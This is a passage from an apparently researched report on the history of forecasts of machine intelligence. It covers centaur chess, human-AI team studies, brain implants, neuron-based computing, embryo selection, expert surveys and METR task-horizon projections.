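In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) wanted a partnership in which people would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results while computers did the routine work. He had kept a log of his own working day and found that he spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think, by looking things up or plotting graphs. He hoped the partnership would think as no human brain ever had. But he expected machines to outdo people eventually, and guessed that the partnership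 might be useful for 15 years before then, though he added that the 15 could be 10 or 500.

In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), Douglas Engelbart, an engineer whose laboratory later developed the computer mouse, defined his goal as making people better at approaching, understanding and solving complex problems. He pointed out that people learn about the world only through limited senses and act on it only through limited motor channels. People who want to wire computers into brains still start from this observation.

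Vinge had hoped that amplification would be clearly safer than AI, but decided that it wouldn't. He thought amplifying individuals could create "a rather sinister elite", and that a mind designed from scratch might be kinder than people, who evolved to treat competition as deadly. Vinge (2005), in notes for another talk, was somewhat more hopeful, because he thought amplified researchers might at least keep up with events as a runaway approached. He accepted the worry about evolved aggression, and suggested encouraging public research (since nobody can ban secret military research) and spreading the benefits to as many people as possible.

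### What happened to the chess teams

One of Vinge's proposals was to let teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments. Programs could already beat almost everyone, but hardly anybody had studied how well a person could play with a program's help.

In 1998, Garry Kasparov played a chess match against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in which each player had a computer to consult. Kasparov (2010), in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, recalled that he wanted "a synthesis of the best of man and machine". He had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, but this match ended 3–3 because the machines cancelled out his advantage in calculation.

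In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, open to any combination of people and machines. Kasparov wrote, in an essay quoted in Laboratorium's *Passages to Ponder, Chess Edition* (2010), that the chess supercomputer Hydra was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop. Two American amateurs running three computers at once won the tournament, and Kasparov attributed their win to their skill at directing the machines. But hardware still mattered, since a team running Hydra won the next tournament, according to ChessBase's *Zor_champ wins Second PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*.

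There were eight of these tournaments by 2008, and people called the mixed teams centaurs. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* uses a stronger engine from 2013 to check 850 centaur performances and 849 by computers alone from the same years. Centaurs took 85 of the top 100 places when performances were ranked by how often they matched the engine's preferred move, but slightly fewer than half when ranked by the average size of their errors. This suggests that centaurs found the best move more often but made larger errors when they missed it.

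By 2014 centaurs had a small advantage over engines playing alone. In *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, Nickel (2014) reported the results of a tournament he directed after 18 of its 29 rounds. Centaurs had won 24 games against engines, lost 13 and drawn 59, for a score of 55.7%. That is equivalent to a lead of about 40 points on the usual chess rating scale, where a 200-point lead corresponds to a score of about 75%. If the two sides were equally strong, wins would still split at least this unevenly about one time in ten.

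The engine with the best hardware did better than the rest. Centaurs had played 30 games against a private program running on 16- and 20-core machines, and the two sides had each won four. According to Nickel, people helped by comparing engines that disagreed and deciding which lines deserved more time. They also used up time and made mistakes. One player passed up a winning attack because he deferred to several engines that rated it as a draw.

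In December 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaZero, a program that had taught itself chess and beaten the leading engine, Stockfish. Marginal Revolution's *The Age of the Centaur Is Over* (2017), a post on an economics blog, concluded that a human now added "absolutely nothing" to a human-machine team. The match could not show this, because no such team played in it. The blog's *Is the age of man-machine cooperation over in chess?* (2018) allowed that people might become useful again by choosing between rival engines of AlphaZero's strength. Its *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024) reported that a program now made that choice, from up to ten systems with different strategies.

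People held out longer in correspondence chess, where they have days for each move and the international federation allows engines. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Jon Edwards (2023) described beating the reigning Russian correspondence champion in a 2017 tournament with a move he had prepared in advance, which engines misjudged unless they searched deeply. Neural-network engines then corrected most of these weaknesses in about two years. Edwards became the 32nd world champion with two wins, one of them due to a clerical error. Of the championship's 136 games, 119 were draws, according to a press article quoted on Slashdot. In the 34th final, 54% of the games had finished by August 2026, and every one was a draw, according to *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2026). Quick draws finish first, so the remaining games may still produce a winner.

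A run of draws doesn't quite prove that the people contribute nothing, because if perfect chess is a draw, two nearly perfect teams will draw whether people or engines choose the moves. *Do humans still provide value in correspondence chess* quotes a former highly ranked player who says that people still find mistakes in published opening books and lead opponents into them. Even if that is right, people now contribute too little to win many games.

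Simulations suggest why a weaker partner stops being useful. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) paired Maia, a program trained to play like a strong amateur, with Leela, an engine that learned by playing itself. When the two disagreed, a "manager" chose between their moves. With partners of nearly equal strength, Maia alone scored 40% against the opponent and Leela 35%. The team scored up to 50% when a strong chess engine was the manager, and 54% when the manager was a network trained to recognise which partner did better in which positions. An "oracle" that could simulate the opponent's replies reached 80%.

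When Shoresh and Loewenstein made Leela much stronger, neither of the realistic managers could make the team play better than Leela alone. The oracle still could, so the weaker player had useful moves to offer, but nobody could identify them without knowing the future.

### Teams outside chess

Chess is an unusually closed problem, and people might have more to add elsewhere. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) looked for experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. They kept 74 of 5,126 papers. Those 74 were published between January 2020 and June 2023 and contained 106 experiments and 370 results. To compare results from different tasks, they used Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, with a correction for small samples.

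Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to search for papers and extract the data. They collected 1,955 results from 420 papers, but only 171 of those results included a test of the AI on its own.

| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

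In both analyses, people did better with AI than without it, but the average human-AI team did worse than its better member would have alone. The second analysis has its own weaknesses, since the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, but it found the same pattern in an almost entirely different set of studies.

In the 2024 analysis, how well teams did depended on whether people or the AI were better at the task, which matters a great deal for Vinge's argument. Teams beat both members by 0.46 when people were better, and fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. One group of researchers had run the same design on several tasks. In classifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the team 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the team 69%. The person had the final say in over 95% of the systems in the analysis, and Vaccaro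 and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves over the machine, while people who are bad at it don't.

Better-designed teams might do better. For tasks that involved creating something, the average result was slightly positive but not clearly different from zero. In the newer analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found more benefit when people and AI handled separate parts of the work. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), which re-analyses the original 74 papers, finds that most of the experiments lacked features that help people learn, such as feedback on whether they had been right. When people got both this feedback and the AI's explanations, the teams tended to outperform both the person and the AI working alone. Explanations without feedback were associated with worse results.

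The experiments also exclude work that neither partner could do alone, and most are short. The best evidence for the loose form of amplification may come from inside the AI companies. METR attributed most of AI's contribution to Anthropic's faster progress to researchers using it as an assistant, much as Licklider described. But the researchers are using it to build better AI, and if people add less as AI gets stronger, the researchers' success shortens the time in which anyone needs them. Amplification would then be a stage on the way to machine intelligence, as Good and Licklider both expected, and would depend on computing power for the same reasons machine intelligence does.

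Vinge had especially high hopes for networks. He thought the Internet might "run us into the Singularity before anything else", with millions of people and their computers acting as one organism. In a small test in 1999, more than 50,000 people, advised by several young experts, voted online on each move of a chess game against Kasparov. Kasparov won after 62 moves, but said he had never put so much effort into a game. The crowd played much better than most of its members could have alone, but not better than the best individual. By 2010 Vinge was pointing out that networks have only a few billion people to connect, however good they become, so most of the room for growth is in the machines. The Internet has since advanced AI in a different way, by supplying the text that language models learn from.

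### Wires into the brain

A brain–computer interface reads signals from a nervous system, sends signals to it, or both. Vinge wrote that a direct link carrying even 100 bits per second would be of great use to stroke patients who could otherwise only pick from menus. He suggested that a connection to the optic nerve might carry about 1 megabit per second, which is one bit per second for each of the nerve's million fibres.

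Several trials since 2023 have measured how quickly and accurately brain implants can turn attempted speech into text. Francis Willett and colleagues (2023), in *A High-Performance Speech Neuroprosthesis*, placed electrodes in the brain of a woman who could no longer speak clearly because of ALS, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling muscles. The system decoded her speech at 62 words a minute, with about 24% of the words wrong. Sean Metzger and colleagues (2023) laid a sheet of 253 electrodes over the brain of a woman paralysed by a stroke, and reached 78 words a minute with 25% wrong. Nicholas Card and colleagues (2024) reduced the error rate to 2.5% for a man with ALS, who conversed at his own pace of about 32 words a minute.

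Converting these speeds to bits per second requires an estimate of how much information a word carries. English has only about one bit per character, or five per word, because readers can guess most letters from what came before. Pointing is easier to measure, because the number of targets on the screen determines how much information each correct choice carries. In 2024 the company Neuralink reported 8 bits per second for its first patient, who moved a cursor by thought.

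| Channel | Words per minute | Bits per second, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Card and colleagues, speech | 32 | 3 |
| Willett and colleagues, speech | 62 | 5 |
| Metzger and colleagues, speech | 78 | 6.5 |
| Neuralink, cursor | – | 8 |
| Ordinary conversation | 160 | 13 |
| Vinge's figure for stroke patients | – | 100 |

These figures ignore errors, so the real rates for speech are a little lower. All of them are less than a tenth of Vinge's 100 bits per second, yet the patients found the systems very useful. Vinge was right about the benefit but greatly overestimated the data rate needed. Lower rates are enough partly because computers do some of the work. The speech systems use a language model to pick the most likely sentence from noisy guesses at the sounds, so progress in AI has improved the interfaces.

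Data flows from machine to brain at far less than a megabit per second. Frank Holz and colleagues (2025) tested an implant that sits under the retina and partly replaces light-sensitive cells lost to disease. It has 378 pixels. Even if each carried one bit 30 times a second, the total would be about 11,000 bits per second, roughly a ninetieth of Vinge's figure, and patients surely take in less. Of the 32 patients assessed after a year, 26 could see meaningfully better.

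All these devices restore something the patient had lost, and they do it more slowly or coarsely than a healthy body would. A healthy person would gain too little from them to justify brain surgery. Better electrodes should narrow the gap, but progress may not continue at the same pace past normal ability. For example, a speech decoder reads the brain's commands to the mouth and throat, so it can't produce a sentence faster than the person can compose it.

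To go further, an interface would have to add a new channel to the brain. Vinge thought this would be vastly harder than tapping an existing one, and that sticking a dense grid of electrodes into an adult brain "certainly won't do it". He suggested putting the grid in while the brain was still forming, and proposed experiments on animal embryos. He also thought that at low data rates, engineers might not have to choose the target neurons precisely, because the brain is flexible enough that the patient would learn to use whichever ones were connected.

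In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom doubted that more bandwidth would help much, because people are limited by how quickly they can make sense of information, and their eyes already deliver far more than they can think about. He argued that extra data would be of little use without upgrades to the parts of the brain that interpret it, which make up almost all of the brain. A device that upgraded those parts would, in his view, amount to an artificial general intelligence. He also argued that people could not simply transfer thoughts between brains, because each brain develops its own way of representing ideas.

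Those who expect people to merge with AI reply that the bottleneck is output. Elon Musk, who co-founded Neuralink, has argued that people take in a lot through their eyes but respond only as fast as their thumbs can type on a phone. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister tested claims like this in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025) and found that typing, playing video games and memorising digits all run at roughly 10 bits per second. Memory contestants aren't held back by their thumbs, so the limit seems to lie in thinking. Zheng and Meister predicted that Musk would communicate with a computer through an implant at about the same rate, and might as well use a telephone. Their figures measure only behaviour, though, and may miss much of a person's thinking.

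Data rates from animal experiments need careful interpretation. In 2025 the company Paradromics reported that its implant conveyed more than 200 bits per second about sounds that researchers had played to sheep. This is a good test of the electrodes, but the rate measures information about what the sheep heard, not deliberate communication.

Kurzweil's answer to the limit on thinking is to extend the brain with artificial neurons. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he expects tiny robots in the blood vessels to connect the cortex to such neurons in data centres during the 2030s. Nobody has built anything close to these robots. If they worked, the added neurons would have to do much of the thinking, so somebody would need both the computing power and the design for an artificial cortex. Most of Bostrom's point therefore still applies to Kurzweil's proposal, which depends on AI rather than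 being an alternative to it.

The human part would then contribute mostly wishes. Vinge, paraphrasing the writer David Brin, imagined the machine as a further layer of cortex while the organic brain supplied desires and goals. The experiments on teams suggest that a person who also insisted on making the decisions would hold such a hybrid back, but they didn't test the separate job of setting goals.

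### Living neurons as hardware

Some researchers have instead put living neurons into computers. In 2022 Brett Kagan and colleagues, many of them at the Australian company Cortical Labs, grew about 800,000 human or mouse neurons on a grid of electrodes and connected them to a simplified version of the video game *Pong*. Electrical pulses indicated the ball's position, and activity in two regions of the culture moved the paddle up or down. The neurons received a short, regular signal when the paddle hit the ball and four seconds of random stimulation when it missed. The researchers expected the cells to change their activity in ways that made their input more predictable.

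Rallies grew longer within about five minutes, but not in cultures that got no feedback. The neurons still played badly. The main dispute was over the paper's title, which said the neurons "exhibit sentience". Kagan and colleagues had defined sentience narrowly, as responding adaptively to sensory input. Fuat Balcı and colleagues objected in the same journal in 2023 that the results didn't justify talk of sentience or intelligence.

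It can also be hard to tell how much the cells contribute when conventional software gives the answers. Hongwei Cai and colleagues (2023) converted recordings of eight speakers into pulses and sent them through a small lump of human brain tissue, which transformed the signals. They then trained an ordinary program to identify the speaker from the tissue's response. Accuracy rose from 51% to 78% over two days of training.

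Cortical Labs began selling a neuron-based computer, the CL1, in 2025 for about $35,000, and also rents access to its machines online. The Swiss company FinalSpark rents remote access to small clumps of brain tissue. Both companies mainly serve researchers, and neither company's product replaces conventional chips. Each CL1 has 800,000 neurons, so matching the roughly 86 billion in a human brain would take about 107,500 machines and cost about $3.8 billion. Those neurons would still be divided among small, separate cultures.

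The company's figures put a rack of 30 machines at 850 to 1,000 watts, or about 30 watts each. That is more than a whole human brain uses, although people often recommend living neurons for their low energy use. Most of the power must go to the electronics and to keeping the cells alive, and larger cultures could reduce this overhead per cell. The cells also die after some months, and whatever they have learned is lost.

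In principle, this route avoids the price of chips, but somebody still has to know what to do with the hardware, which is the problem McCarthy raised about Moravec's millionfold increase. Neurons make this problem worse in one respect, because nobody can copy a trained culture the way they can copy a file.

### Choosing embryos

The last of Vinge's routes changes the brain itself. Parents who use IVF can already pay companies to rank their embryos by a genetic score for intelligence. This hardly depends on computing power, beyond what it takes to read DNA and compare it with test results.

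Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated the possible gains in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014). They assumed that the common genetic differences between embryos of the same couple produce a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points. The best of ten random draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected gain is

7.5 × 1.54 = 11.5 points.

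If the genetic score predicted IQ perfectly, choosing one of two embryos would gain 4.2 IQ points, and choosing one of a thousand would gain only 24.3. Using the scores available in 2019, Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated an average gain of about 2.5 points, with results varying widely between families.

Repeating the selection over several generations would produce larger gains. If scientists could make eggs and sperm from an embryo's stem cells, they could breed those generations in a laboratory within a few years. Shulman and Bostrom gave 65 IQ points as an upper limit for five rounds of choosing one embryo in ten. Nobody has yet made usable human eggs or sperm this way, and a genetic score based on today's population might not predict much so far outside that population's range.

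However large the gain from genetic selection, someone selected as an embryo in 2026 would not start doing research until about 2051, two decades after the latest date in Vinge's forecast. If the price-performance of AI chips kept doubling every 1.7 years, a dollar would by then buy about 27,000 times as much computation as in 2026. Genetic selection could therefore contribute to a first superhuman intelligence only if progress in machine intelligence stalled for a generation.

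## How the emphasis has changed since 1950

Since 1950, forecasters have usually expected human-level machine intelligence within a few decades, but for very different reasons. The table below compares thirteen forecasts, most by people already mentioned in this report. Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, made his in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965). *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006), by the neural-network researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, extrapolated from the dates of past breakthroughs. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a survey of 170 people with an interest in AI. The AI Futures Project is a nonprofit that publishes forecasts and scenarios, and the Forecasting Research Institute questions panels of experts and of "superforecasters", people with a good record of predicting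 world events.

| Forecaster | Main driver | Event | Date given | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | Programming and teaching | Machine plays the imitation game well | About 2000 | Missed; a language model passed a five-minute test in 2025 |
| Simon, 1965 | Programs | Machines can do any work a person can | 1985 | Missed |
| Good, 1965 | Ideas and highly parallel hardware | Ultraintelligent machine | By 2000 | Missed |
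| Moravec, 1976 | Raw hardware | Brain-equivalent hardware for $1 million | 1986 | Missed by a factor of about 600 |
| Solomonoff, 1985 | Theory of problem solving, then spending | Runaway growth in machine research | About 2036, if the software was ready | Open |
| Vinge, 1993 | Hardware, through several routes | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005–2030 | Open |
| Moravec, 1998 | Hardware | Brain-equivalent hardware for $1,000 | 2020s | Roughly reached on graphics chips |
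| Kurzweil, 2005 | Computing prices and brain science | Turing test, then singularity | 2029 and 2045 | Open, but prices fell much more slowly than he expected |
| Schmidhuber, 2006 | Hardware and learning algorithms | Breakthroughs converge on an "Omega point" | 2030–2040 | Open |
| Müller and Bostrom's respondents, 2012–13 | Mixed | Machine does most professions as well as a typical person | 2040 (even odds) | Open |
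| Cotra, 2020 | Training compute | Transformative AI | 2050, later 2040 | Open |
| AI Futures Project, 2025 | Automated AI research | AI codes better than the best engineers | March 2027 | Open |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026 | Pooled judgement | Artificial general intelligence | 2050, if it comes before 2100 | Open |

All three forecasts of machine intelligence whose dates have passed were too early. Moravec's 1998 forecast was much more accurate, but it was about the price of hardware.

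### Why the favoured driver changed

The famous forecasts fit a simple history fairly well, though what most researchers believed fits it much less well. In this history, the emphasis was on programs and ideas in the 1950s and 1960s, raw hardware in the 1970s and 1980s, several parallel routes in the 1990s, computing trends combined with brain science in the 2000s, and machine learning in the 2010s. In the 2020s, it moved from training compute to measured abilities and automated research.

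Simon had some reason to be optimistic about programs. In 1956 the Logic Theorist, which he wrote with Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw, proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a work on the foundations of mathematics. Three people had got that far on a 1950s computer, so hardware didn't look like the main obstacle. But in the same year as Simon's forecast, Good thought that an ultraintelligent machine would need an enormous number of parts working at once.

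By the early 1970s, progress in AI had disappointed its funders. In Britain, the mathematician James Lighthill criticised the field so severely in a 1973 report that it lost most of its public funding. Intel had begun selling microprocessors in 1971, and Moravec could use the falling price of transistors to forecast dates, whereas nobody had a comparable trend for ideas. If computers were a million times too slow, as he argued, AI researchers were also hardly to blame for the disappointing progress.

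There is little sign that the field as a whole shared his hopes. In 1972 Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, polled 67 computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. According to figures reproduced by Müller and Bostrom, 29% of those who gave a date expected adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, and 40% thought it would take more than 50. The emphasis on "raw hardware" in the 1970s was also more Moravec's than the field's. The most fashionable AI programs of the following decade were expert systems, which apply rules collected from human specialists, and their builders thought that machines mainly lacked knowledge.

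The market for expert systems collapsed in the late 1980s, while personal computers and the Internet spread quickly. By 1993, it was easier to see computers making people more capable than becoming intelligent themselves. This probably helped persuade Vinge that networks and interfaces deserved as much attention as AI. Licklider and Engelbart had described partnerships between people and computers thirty years earlier, but Vinge treated these approaches as different routes to the singularity.

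Kurzweil turned to brain science to answer the objection that nobody knew how to write the software. If brain scanners improved as quickly as computers, researchers could copy the brain's design instead of inventing one. He was encouraged by the Human Genome Project, which had sped up exponentially and finished in 2003. AI researchers were far more doubtful. At AI@50, a 2006 conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary, 123 people answered a question about when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Müller and Bostrom report that 41% chose "more than 50 years" and another 41% chose "never". Only 27 of 110 thought that within 25 years people would understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought.

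The shift to machine learning has the clearest cause, which is AlexNet's wide win in a 2012 image-recognition contest after learning from over a million labelled pictures on two graphics chips. But Turing had already proposed a learning machine in 1950, and Schmidhuber had made learning central to his forecast in 2006.

Schmidhuber's argument shows how easily the supposed stages overlap. He thought that radical breakthroughs in computing came about twice as fast each time, and gave these examples:

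- the first mechanical calculator, in 1623;
- Babbage's design for a programmable computer, in the 1830s;
- the theory of computation and the first working programmable computers, between 1931 and 1941;
- the World Wide Web, in 1990.

The next breakthrough was therefore due 25 years later, in 2015, and the one after that 12.5 years later. The intervals (25 + 12.5 + 6.25 + ...) add up to 50 years, so the series converges on 2040, the end of the range he gave for the Omega point. He also expected some computers to match a brain's raw power by 2015. He was convinced that software would keep up, partly because new neural networks could learn from long sequences.

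Choosing different breakthroughs would give a different date, and Schmidhuber himself wondered whether the pattern might come from the way people remember history. His hardware forecast is easier to check. The fastest supercomputer of 2015 performed 3.4 × 10^16 operations a second, more than most estimates for a brain. But he had assumed a thousandfold improvement per decade, and ten years later the top machine in the same ranking was only about 53 times as fast. Computing power grew faster in clusters of AI chips, largely because companies spent much more on them.

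Forecasters turned to training compute in 2020 because the scaling laws let developers predict a model's measured performance from the compute they planned to use. Training compute became less useful for forecasting within a few years, as the leading companies stopped publishing how much they used and found other ways to improve their models. Models had also become good enough for testers to give them realistic work. When models began to help with AI research, forecasters had to estimate how much they would speed up the rest of that research.

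### What researchers said about hardware

In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom invited 549 people to take a survey that asked which research approaches might contribute most to high-level machine intelligence. Respondents could choose as many as they liked. "Cognitive science" came first with 47.9%, followed by integrated cognitive architectures and algorithms from computational neuroscience, each with 42.0%. Artificial neural networks got 39.6%, faster hardware 37.3% and large datasets 35.5%. Whole brain emulation, which means scanning a brain in detail and running a working model of it on a computer, got 29.0%, and nearly a third of respondents chose a method not yet known.

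This gives some support to the idea that people in this period looked to the brain. Hardware was one of many candidates, chosen slightly less often than neural networks and slightly more often than data, although those three turned out to work best together. But the sample wasn't typical of AI researchers. The largest group, 72 of the 170, had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence, and 46% of that group chose whole brain emulation. None of the 29 respondents from a list of the most cited AI authors chose it.

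The approach people favoured had no clear relation to the date they gave, so a change in emphasis does not necessarily mean that forecasts changed.

Ten years later, researchers gave hardware more credit. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) received answers to at least some of its questions from 738 people who had published at two major machine-learning conferences, about 17% of those invited. One set of questions asked them to estimate how much less progress AI would have made in the recent past with less of a given input.

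| Imagined change | Progress lost, median answer |
|---|---|
| Hardware costs fall 5-fold instead of 20-fold | 60% |
| Half as much algorithmic progress | 50% |
| Half as much work on training data | 50% |
| Half as much funding | 35% |
| Half as many researchers | 25% |

Hardware comes first, but the changes being compared aren't equally large. If hardware costs fall 5-fold instead of 20-fold, a fixed budget buys a quarter of the computing power, whereas the funding question is about losing only half of the money. If halving funding leaves 65% of the progress, halving it twice leaves 0.65 × 0.65 = 42%. That is a loss of 58%, almost exactly the answer for hardware, so the respondents may have thought that computing power matters about as much as the money that buys it. They did seem to value it more than extra people, because by the same calculation, cutting the number of researchers to a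 quarter would mean a loss of 44%.

Researchers can think hardware is important without thinking it is sufficient. According to Futurism's *Tip the Scales*, scientists at the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 AI researchers, and 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI). McCarthy made roughly the same objection to Moravec in 1976. The survey answers depend on what counts as a current approach, however, since a small change to a training method could be either a continuation or a new idea.

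### How researchers' dates moved

Surveys also show whether researchers' expectations changed along with the famous forecasts. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers. It defined high-level machine intelligence more strictly than Müller and Bostrom did, requiring machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Baobao Zhang and colleagues ran a similar survey in 2019, published as *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), and AI Impacts repeated the 2016 questions in 2022 and 2023.

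| Survey | Number of respondents | What the machine must do | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2040 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 352 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2061 |
| *Forecasting AI Progress*, 2019 | Newly contacted researchers only | Almost all economically relevant tasks | 2060 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2059 |
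| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2047 |

Researchers' predicted dates hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, although the computing power used in training grew enormously. When Zhang and colleagues asked the 2016 respondents again in 2019, their combined date had moved later, from 2062 to 2076. Then, between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023, the estimate moved more than a decade earlier. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 in those months, while nothing unusual happened to hardware prices. Researchers seem to have responded to what the machines could do, which fits the later shift towards measuring abilities.

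The wording of a question can matter more than any of this. Some researchers in 2016 answered a question about when machines could fully automate every occupation, which is logically much the same as doing every task. Grace and colleagues got even odds after 122 years for that version, compared with 45 years for the other. In the 2023 survey, the two dates were still 69 years apart, 2116 and 2047, as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, point out. (Language models wrote most of the first draft of that review for the research organisation RAND, with people directing and checking the work.)

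Forecasts also varied widely by where researchers had been undergraduates. In 2016, those who had studied in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, and those who had studied in North America expected it in 74. Seniority and citation counts didn't predict the answers. If the forecasts reflected technical knowledge, the most experienced researchers would probably have answered at least a little differently from the rest.

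Some of the nearer-term forecasts were too late. Respondents to the 2016 survey expected AI to write good high-school essays by 2026, but language models could do so by about 2023.

### The record of earlier predictions

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used a database of 257 statements about the future of AI. They took the 95 that gave a date for something like human-level AI and reduced each to a single year. The predictions often differed by fifty years, and about a third placed AI 16 to 25 years away. The 15 predictions that had already failed followed the same pattern.

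They also tested a popular joke that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save their own lives. They found little support for it. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 fell within five years of the expected death.

Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts and non-experts made almost identical predictions, turned out to rest on a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the column they had used recorded how someone arrived at a prediction, such as by relying on expert authority, not whether the person was an expert. Kurzweil, Good and Moravec each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong regrouped the data.

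| Group | AI 10 to 25 years away | AI more than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers on artificial general intelligence | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The percentages are rough because each group has so few predictions. After the correction, though, ordinary AI researchers look noticeably more cautious than futurists and AGI researchers, if not necessarily more accurate. This difference suggests that a history based on famous forecasts will exaggerate how soon people expected AI. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* gives two reasons for a bias of this kind: optimists are more likely to become experts, and publishers prefer optimistic predictions.

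A more lasting part of Armstrong and Sotala's study is its distinction between "grind" and "insight". Grind is steady work by many engineers. People can often predict its progress, and Moore's law is the best example. Nobody can reliably predict when an insight will come. Armstrong and Sotala found a class of forecasts that they called "Moore's law hence AI", in which AI arrives once computers match some property of the brain. These are predictions of grind, so they work only if AI requires no new insights, and forecasters often gave no argument for that assumption.

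### Vinge and Kurzweil keep their dates

In 1993, Vinge based his window of 2005 to 2030 largely on the trend in hardware, and gave the number of routes to a singularity as a further reason for confidence. He still began his 2005 talk by assuming that computing would keep improving exponentially for a few decades, but he also described what failure would look like: large software projects would collapse, demand for hardware would fall behind Moore's law, and software would be too poor to support radical hardware research. He distinguished a "soft takeoff", which takes years, from a "hard takeoff", which might take less than 100 hours and give no obvious warning.

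In notes for a talk five years later, Vinge (2010) kept the same dates and said that hardware was still on Moravec's schedule. But he now called the range of projects one of the strongest arguments for a singularity. He no longer gave biological improvement its own heading, and he gave more prominence to an idea from the 2005 talk that he now called "Digital Gaia", a world full of tiny networked sensors and processors. He considered it a clear and credible route.

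All the routes that Vinge listed in 2010 use computers, so they could still fail together. Having many routes raises the chance that one will eventually succeed, but it gives no reason to expect success before 2030 in particular. Vinge's window therefore still depended on the hardware trend, even after he had shifted his emphasis away from it.

Kurzweil kept his dates, 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity, but changed his explanation of how they would be met. In 2005 he expected detailed models of the brain to supply the software. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) he put much more weight on large neural networks, which he thought cheap computation had finally made practical.

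In 2025, $1,000 bought hundreds of times less computation than Kurzweil's 2005 curve required, and AI has advanced without the detailed brain models that he expected to supply its software. If his 2029 forecast proves right, he will deserve credit for the date, but his original argument for it will still have failed at these two steps. He derived his dates from the details he got wrong, although a defender could fairly say that he was right about the general cause, cheap computation.

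### Dates from the length of tasks

Since 2025 many forecasters have started from a measure by METR, the nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems. Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They use tasks that a computer can mostly score automatically, mainly in software and related fields, and measure or estimate how long each takes a skilled person. AI models then attempt the same tasks. For each model, they fit a curve to its success rate, which one can write as

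P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs and β sets how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. When t = h, the model succeeds half the time, and METR calls h the model's 50% time horizon.

A horizon of one hour means that the model completes about half of the tasks that take a person an hour. People often misread it as the time the model spends working, which may be only minutes, or as the length of task it can do reliably. In the original study, the tasks that models completed 80% of the time were only about a fifth as long as those they completed half the time.

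In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated that month, had a horizon of at least 16 hours.

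METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its tasks are too short. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would succeed on about 65% of tasks that take a person eight hours, and one with a 50% horizon of 32 hours would succeed on about 77%. With thirty such tasks, chance alone shifts a success rate by around nine percentage points, so a tester could easily confuse the two models. Longer tasks would help, but someone has to write them and find skilled people to spend days or weeks on each.

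The next table uses the doubling time to calculate a date, starting from 16 hours in March 2026. Its middle row uses a doubling time of 4.2 months, which *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reported for METR's 80% horizon.

| Doubling time | Horizon of a working month (167 hours) | Horizon of a working year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | November 2027 |
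| 4.2 months | May 2027 | August 2028 |
| 196 days | January 2028 | December 2029 |

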